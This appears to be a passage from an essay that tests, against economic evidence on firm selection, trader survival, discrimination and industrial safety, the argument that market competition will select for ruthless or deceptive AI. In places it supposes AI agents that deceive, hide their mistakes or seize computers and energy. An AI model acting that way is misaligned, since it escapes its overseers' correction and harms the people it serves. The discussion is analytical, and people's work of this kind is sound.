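In 1953, Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion than Alchian had. He allowed that firms might act from habit or chance, but argued that those whose behaviour matched that of a well-informed profit maximiser would prosper and expand, while the others would lose resources. He thought economists could therefore treat all firms as if they maximised profits. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that selection can favour profit maximisers only if some exist. Alchian's argument shows at most that better firms replace worse ones. A forecaster who moves from "the more ruthless of two AI systems will spread" to "AI will become as ruthless as possible" takes the same extra step as Friedman, and needs evidence that such an AI exists or will soon appear.

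### What firms pass on, and whether success brings growth

The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's analogy in 1952 because it left out human motives. Firms innovate because somebody in them is trying to achieve something, and to call the result a chance mutation leaves it unexplained. She also thought that such analogies made the growth of big business look natural and even inevitable, as Levallois describes in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?* Penrose quoted the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who called the growth of a large business the survival of the fittest and compared it to producing a splendid rose by sacrificing the buds around it. (His example is closer to breeding than to natural selection, since a gardener chooses which buds to cut.)

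Penrose's objection concerns heredity. Alchian had proposed imitation as its economic counterpart, since firms copy the pricing rules and accounting habits of successful rivals. But managers can drop a practice as deliberately as they adopted it. A thriving firm may abandon the practice that made it thrive, and a struggling one may change course before competition removes it. Penrose later grew friendlier to evolutionary economics, but anyone forecasting the traits of AI systems still has to account for developers' ability to change those traits deliberately.

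Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, challenged Friedman's version of the selection argument. A firm that does the right thing by chance this year will have more money next year, but may spend it on doing something else. Selection can work only if firms keep their habits from one year to the next. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter as trying to identify the circumstances in which selection could favour maximisers at all. In later work, Winter and Richard Nelson treated lasting routines as the economic equivalent of genes.

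A selection forecast must also assume that successful firms grow. A firm that earns 10 per cent a year on its capital grows by only 2 per cent if its owners take out 8 per cent, while one that earns 6 per cent grows by 5 per cent if its owners take out 1 per cent. If the two start out equal in size, the less profitable firm will be more than four times as large as the other after 50 years. In terms of the Price equation, profit increases a firm's fitness only to the extent that its owners reinvest it.

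Maximising profit can shorten a firm's life. In a model by Dutta and Radner that Blume and Easley describe, owners who want the highest expected stream of dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm. Eventually a run of losses uses up that reserve, and the firm goes bankrupt. A firm with more cautious owners would keep a larger reserve and could survive longer.

Nelson and Winter built a model in which profit maximisers take over by reinvesting what they earn, but they kept prices fixed and gave every firm the same technology. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) let prices move. Under fairly reasonable conditions, the maximisers still drove out the rest. But as firms grew, they changed the prices of what they bought and sold, and so changed which firms were most profitable, just as reckless AI agents might lose their advantage once they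 were common. In some of the paper's examples, this process never settled down, and output stayed inefficient indefinitely. So Friedman's forecast that maximisers will take over can be true even if his forecast that the economy will look as the textbooks say is false. When Blume and Easley added lending and outside investment, which this model left out, investors with mistaken expectations could go on funding badly run firms for ever.

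### Which traders survive

Economists have similarly forecast that in financial markets, traders with mistaken beliefs will lose their money to traders with accurate ones. Theorists have worked out when this is true.

Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and bet every day on whether it will rain. Each divides her money between the two outcomes according to how likely she thinks they are, and whoever backed the right outcome shares the pot in proportion to her bet. It rains on 60 per cent of days. One trader knows this, and the other thinks the chance is 50 per cent. On each rainy day, the mistaken trader's wealth falls to five-sixths of what it was relative to the accurate trader's, and on each dry day it rises by a quarter. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, the mistaken trader has

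(5/6)⁶⁰ × (5/4)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

times as much as the accurate one, or about 12 per cent of their combined wealth. The longer they play, the closer her share gets to zero.

Now suppose that the accurate trader spends 5 per cent of her wealth each day before betting, and the mistaken one spends 2 per cent. After the same 100 days, the mistaken trader is three times as rich as the accurate one, because her lower spending more than makes up for her error.

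Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, where traders can make deals about every possible future event. They proved that a trader's survival in such a market depends only on her beliefs and her patience, meaning how much she values later consumption compared with consumption now. Her attitude to risk makes no difference. Among equally patient traders, the market selects those with accurate beliefs. It also favours traders who revise their beliefs correctly in response to evidence, provided they considered the truth possible at the start.

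The result can fail in incomplete markets, and real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against everything. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that better-informed traders save less and consume more now. This is sensible for each of them, but it shrinks their wealth until the optimists own almost everything.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, found another way for mistaken traders to win. The mistaken traders in their model misjudge risk. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain 30 per cent or lose 10 per cent each year, and a cautious trader who understands this keeps half her wealth in cash. Over one good year and one bad one, she gains about 9 per cent, while an overconfident trader who puts everything into the share gains 17 per cent. After ten good years and ten bad ones,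 the cautious trader's wealth has grown 2.4-fold and the overconfident trader's 4.8-fold. The cautious trader has made no mistake, because she dislikes risk and accepts a lower return to reduce it. Yet De Long and colleagues concluded that overconfident traders would almost certainly come to own most of the wealth, even though they also consumed more.

Their model assumes that traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that such traders are not really trading with one another. If overconfident traders came to dominate an actual market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders might profit from them. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about prices.

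Selection reliably favours accurate beliefs if traders are equally patient, can trade on every eventuality, and set prices by trading with one another. These are conditions on the third premise, that a trait causes its owners to leave more successors. Economists took about half a century after Alchian to establish when accuracy wins, even though it looks like an obvious advantage in a trader and they had precise definitions of belief and wealth. Deceptiveness can look like an obvious advantage in a commercial AI agent in much the same way.

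### Persistent gaps between firms

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, whereas they would be about equally efficient if competition quickly removed the inefficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on these differences and finds many causes, some within managers' control and some not. Within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Hsieh's *Productivity Issues and Economic Growth* gives even larger ratios for China (5.6) and India (5.7), measured by the value of what plants produce.

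Productivity gaps between plants in the same industry last for years. If plants grew in proportion to their productivity, a type twice as productive as its rivals would go from 1 to 99 per cent of its industry in 13 rounds of growth. So either growth depends only loosely on productivity, or new unproductive plants keep appearing, or both.

Giovanni Dosi and colleagues tested the first possibility in 2015 with data on firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Productivity accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in firms' growth. Most of that came from changes in a firm's own productivity, and very little from its productivity relative to its rivals', which is what selection depends on.

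Part of the explanation may be that markets reward something other than efficiency. Suppose one bakery turns a day's inputs into 120 loaves and sells them at £1.00 each. Another turns the same inputs into 100 loaves but sells them at £1.30 each because it is the only bakery near a station. The first is more efficient, but the second takes in £130, compared with £120 for the first. Economists who can see only revenue will call the second more productive.

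Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Physically more efficient producers tended to charge lower prices, while those that looked more productive by revenue tended to charge higher ones. Efficiency and strong demand each affected survival, and earlier studies had underestimated both effects by combining them. The 2005 working paper also reports that young producers charge less than established ones, so revenue figures understate the newcomers' efficiency.

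Foster and colleagues cite considerable evidence that industries become more productive partly because better businesses displace worse ones. But a firm can also prosper because of its location or its loyal customers, so a forecast based on efficiency alone would be wrong about many individual firms.

### Becker's forecast about discrimination

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) applied similar reasoning to racial prejudice. Suppose prejudiced employers avoid hiring black workers, whose wages fall to 90 while equally productive white workers earn 100. An employer without prejudice can hire black workers, save 10 on each, undercut its rivals and expand. As such employers compete for black workers, the wage gap should close, and employers who keep paying more for white workers should shrink or fail.

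The forecast that competition will drive out discrimination depends on who holds the prejudice. If white customers refuse to deal with black staff, an employer who discriminates may earn more than one who doesn't, and competition will then favor discrimination. The covariance between discrimination and success can therefore be negative in a warehouse, where customers don't meet the staff, and positive in a shop in the same town.

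More than sixty years later, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent over 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest employers in the United States. Their 2022 paper reports that employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively black names than those with distinctively white names. The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost. The differences between companies were also consistent across time and place, so they were not due to a particular manager or month.

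Devah Pager reported evidence on the other side in 2016. She had helped run a 2004 experiment in New York that sent matched black, white and Latino men to apply in person for the same entry-level jobs. Six years later, she checked which employers were still in business. Of those that had discriminated, 36 per cent had closed, compared with 17 per cent of the others.

Pager's result is what Becker would have predicted, but it rests on a small number of firms, and the six years included a severe recession. It also can't show that discrimination caused the closures, because a badly managed business might both choose staff carelessly and run out of money.

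The two studies are compatible. Kline and colleagues found that companies with larger racial gaps tended to be less profitable, so selection may well have worked in the direction Becker expected, even among very large companies. But these companies seldom go out of business, and a company with other advantages can bear a small cost for a long time.

Even the difference in survival that Pager found would reduce discrimination slowly. If 64 per cent of discriminating firms and 83 per cent of the others survive each six-year period, the odds that a firm discriminates fall by a factor of 1.3 per period. Discriminating firms would need about 50 years to fall from half of all firms to a tenth. This assumes that no new firm discriminates, but people who grew up with the same prejudices as everyone else start new firms all the time. In the Price equation, this has the same effect as a steady supply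 of reckless new AI agents.

Becker's forecast therefore mainly illustrates the fourth premise, enough time, and the role of traits that enter a population from outside. It is also hard to test over the long run, because the United States outlawed racial discrimination in employment in 1964, seven years after Becker's book. Nobody can say how far competition alone would have reduced discrimination by now.

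### Does competition make technology less safe?

The forecast closest to the one about AI is that rival companies will cut corners on safety, so a dangerous technology becomes more dangerous as the market grows. Boudry and Friederich test this on two technologies that could easily have followed that pattern.

Flying has become much safer over the decades, although airlines and aircraft makers compete hard. Better engineering explains part of this. Passengers also care a great deal about safety, so an airline with a bad reputation loses customers, and the industry investigates every accident thoroughly. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the expensive legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. National and international regulators also set rules for every airline at once.

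Some early critics of nuclear energy predicted that competing suppliers would rush to build cheap reactors and let safety standards slip. Boudry and Friederich report that the opposite happened. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the major accidents, and the estimated risk of reactor core damage has fallen. Some analysts think the rules have become too strict and have held back a clean source of energy.

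Critics also feared that civilian reactors would help spread nuclear weapons. The record on this is less clear. Some countries used help with civilian energy to support a weapons programme, but others gave up the option of building weapons in return for that help.

These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but Hendrycks already accepts that technologies can become safer in competitive markets. They are weaker evidence about what competition does on its own, because regulators were closely involved in both industries. Nuclear power is an especially imperfect test, since many reactor operators were state-owned or had a local monopoly. The two technologies are also not a random sample. By contrast, petrol companies sold leaded fuel for decades because it made engines run better, even though the lead harmed people who had no say in the purchase. Leaded fuel disappeared only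 as governments restricted it.

Aviation and leaded petrol differ in who bears the harm and how soon they find out. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, makes the news the same day, and leaves wreckage for investigators to examine. Lead damaged the health of strangers slowly, and no driver could trace it to a particular brand. Safety therefore increases an airline's sales, but it adds to a petrol company's costs without attracting customers, so it is unprofitable unless a law makes the company pay for the harm. The cases bear on the third premise because they show that the covariance between harm and commercial success can be positive or negative, and on the fifth because regulation and liability can change its sign.

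Boudry and Friederich also conclude that competition need not erode safety if customers, regulators and courts all penalise danger. They give two reasons why such penalties may be harder to arrange for AI.

AI is hard to regulate partly because it has so many uses. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of ways, such as losing its coolant, and engineers can list these and guard against each one. Inspectors trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can watch a few essential steps, such as uranium enrichment. AI, by contrast, could do harm by helping someone make a biological weapon, concentrating political power, or seizing computers and energy for itself, and there may be dangers that regulators can't write rules for because nobody has thought of them.

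Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would favour selfish AI in particular. People who want different things from a system with many uses will test it in different ways, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why these tests should together favour selfishness. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that a wide range of uses is enough to make AI selfish. But tests for many separate jobs might all miss the same trait, such as a habit of hiding mistakes, if no tester is responsible for checking for it.

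The second reason is that developers understand AI systems less well than engineers understand reactors and aircraft. Boudry and Friederich answer by comparing developers to breeders who did not understand genetics, a comparison Boudry also used against Müller and colleagues. Those breeders sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, but they still chose what to keep. Some plant breeders still bombard seeds with radiation and see what grows.

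Selection without understanding works best for traits whose effects are easy to notice, such as poison in a potato. If an AI system's harmful trait appears only rarely, or harms people who never hear about the system, customers and courts have nothing to penalise. However hard AI makers competed, AI would then resemble leaded petrol, whose harm was hard to trace, more than aviation, where crashes are obvious.
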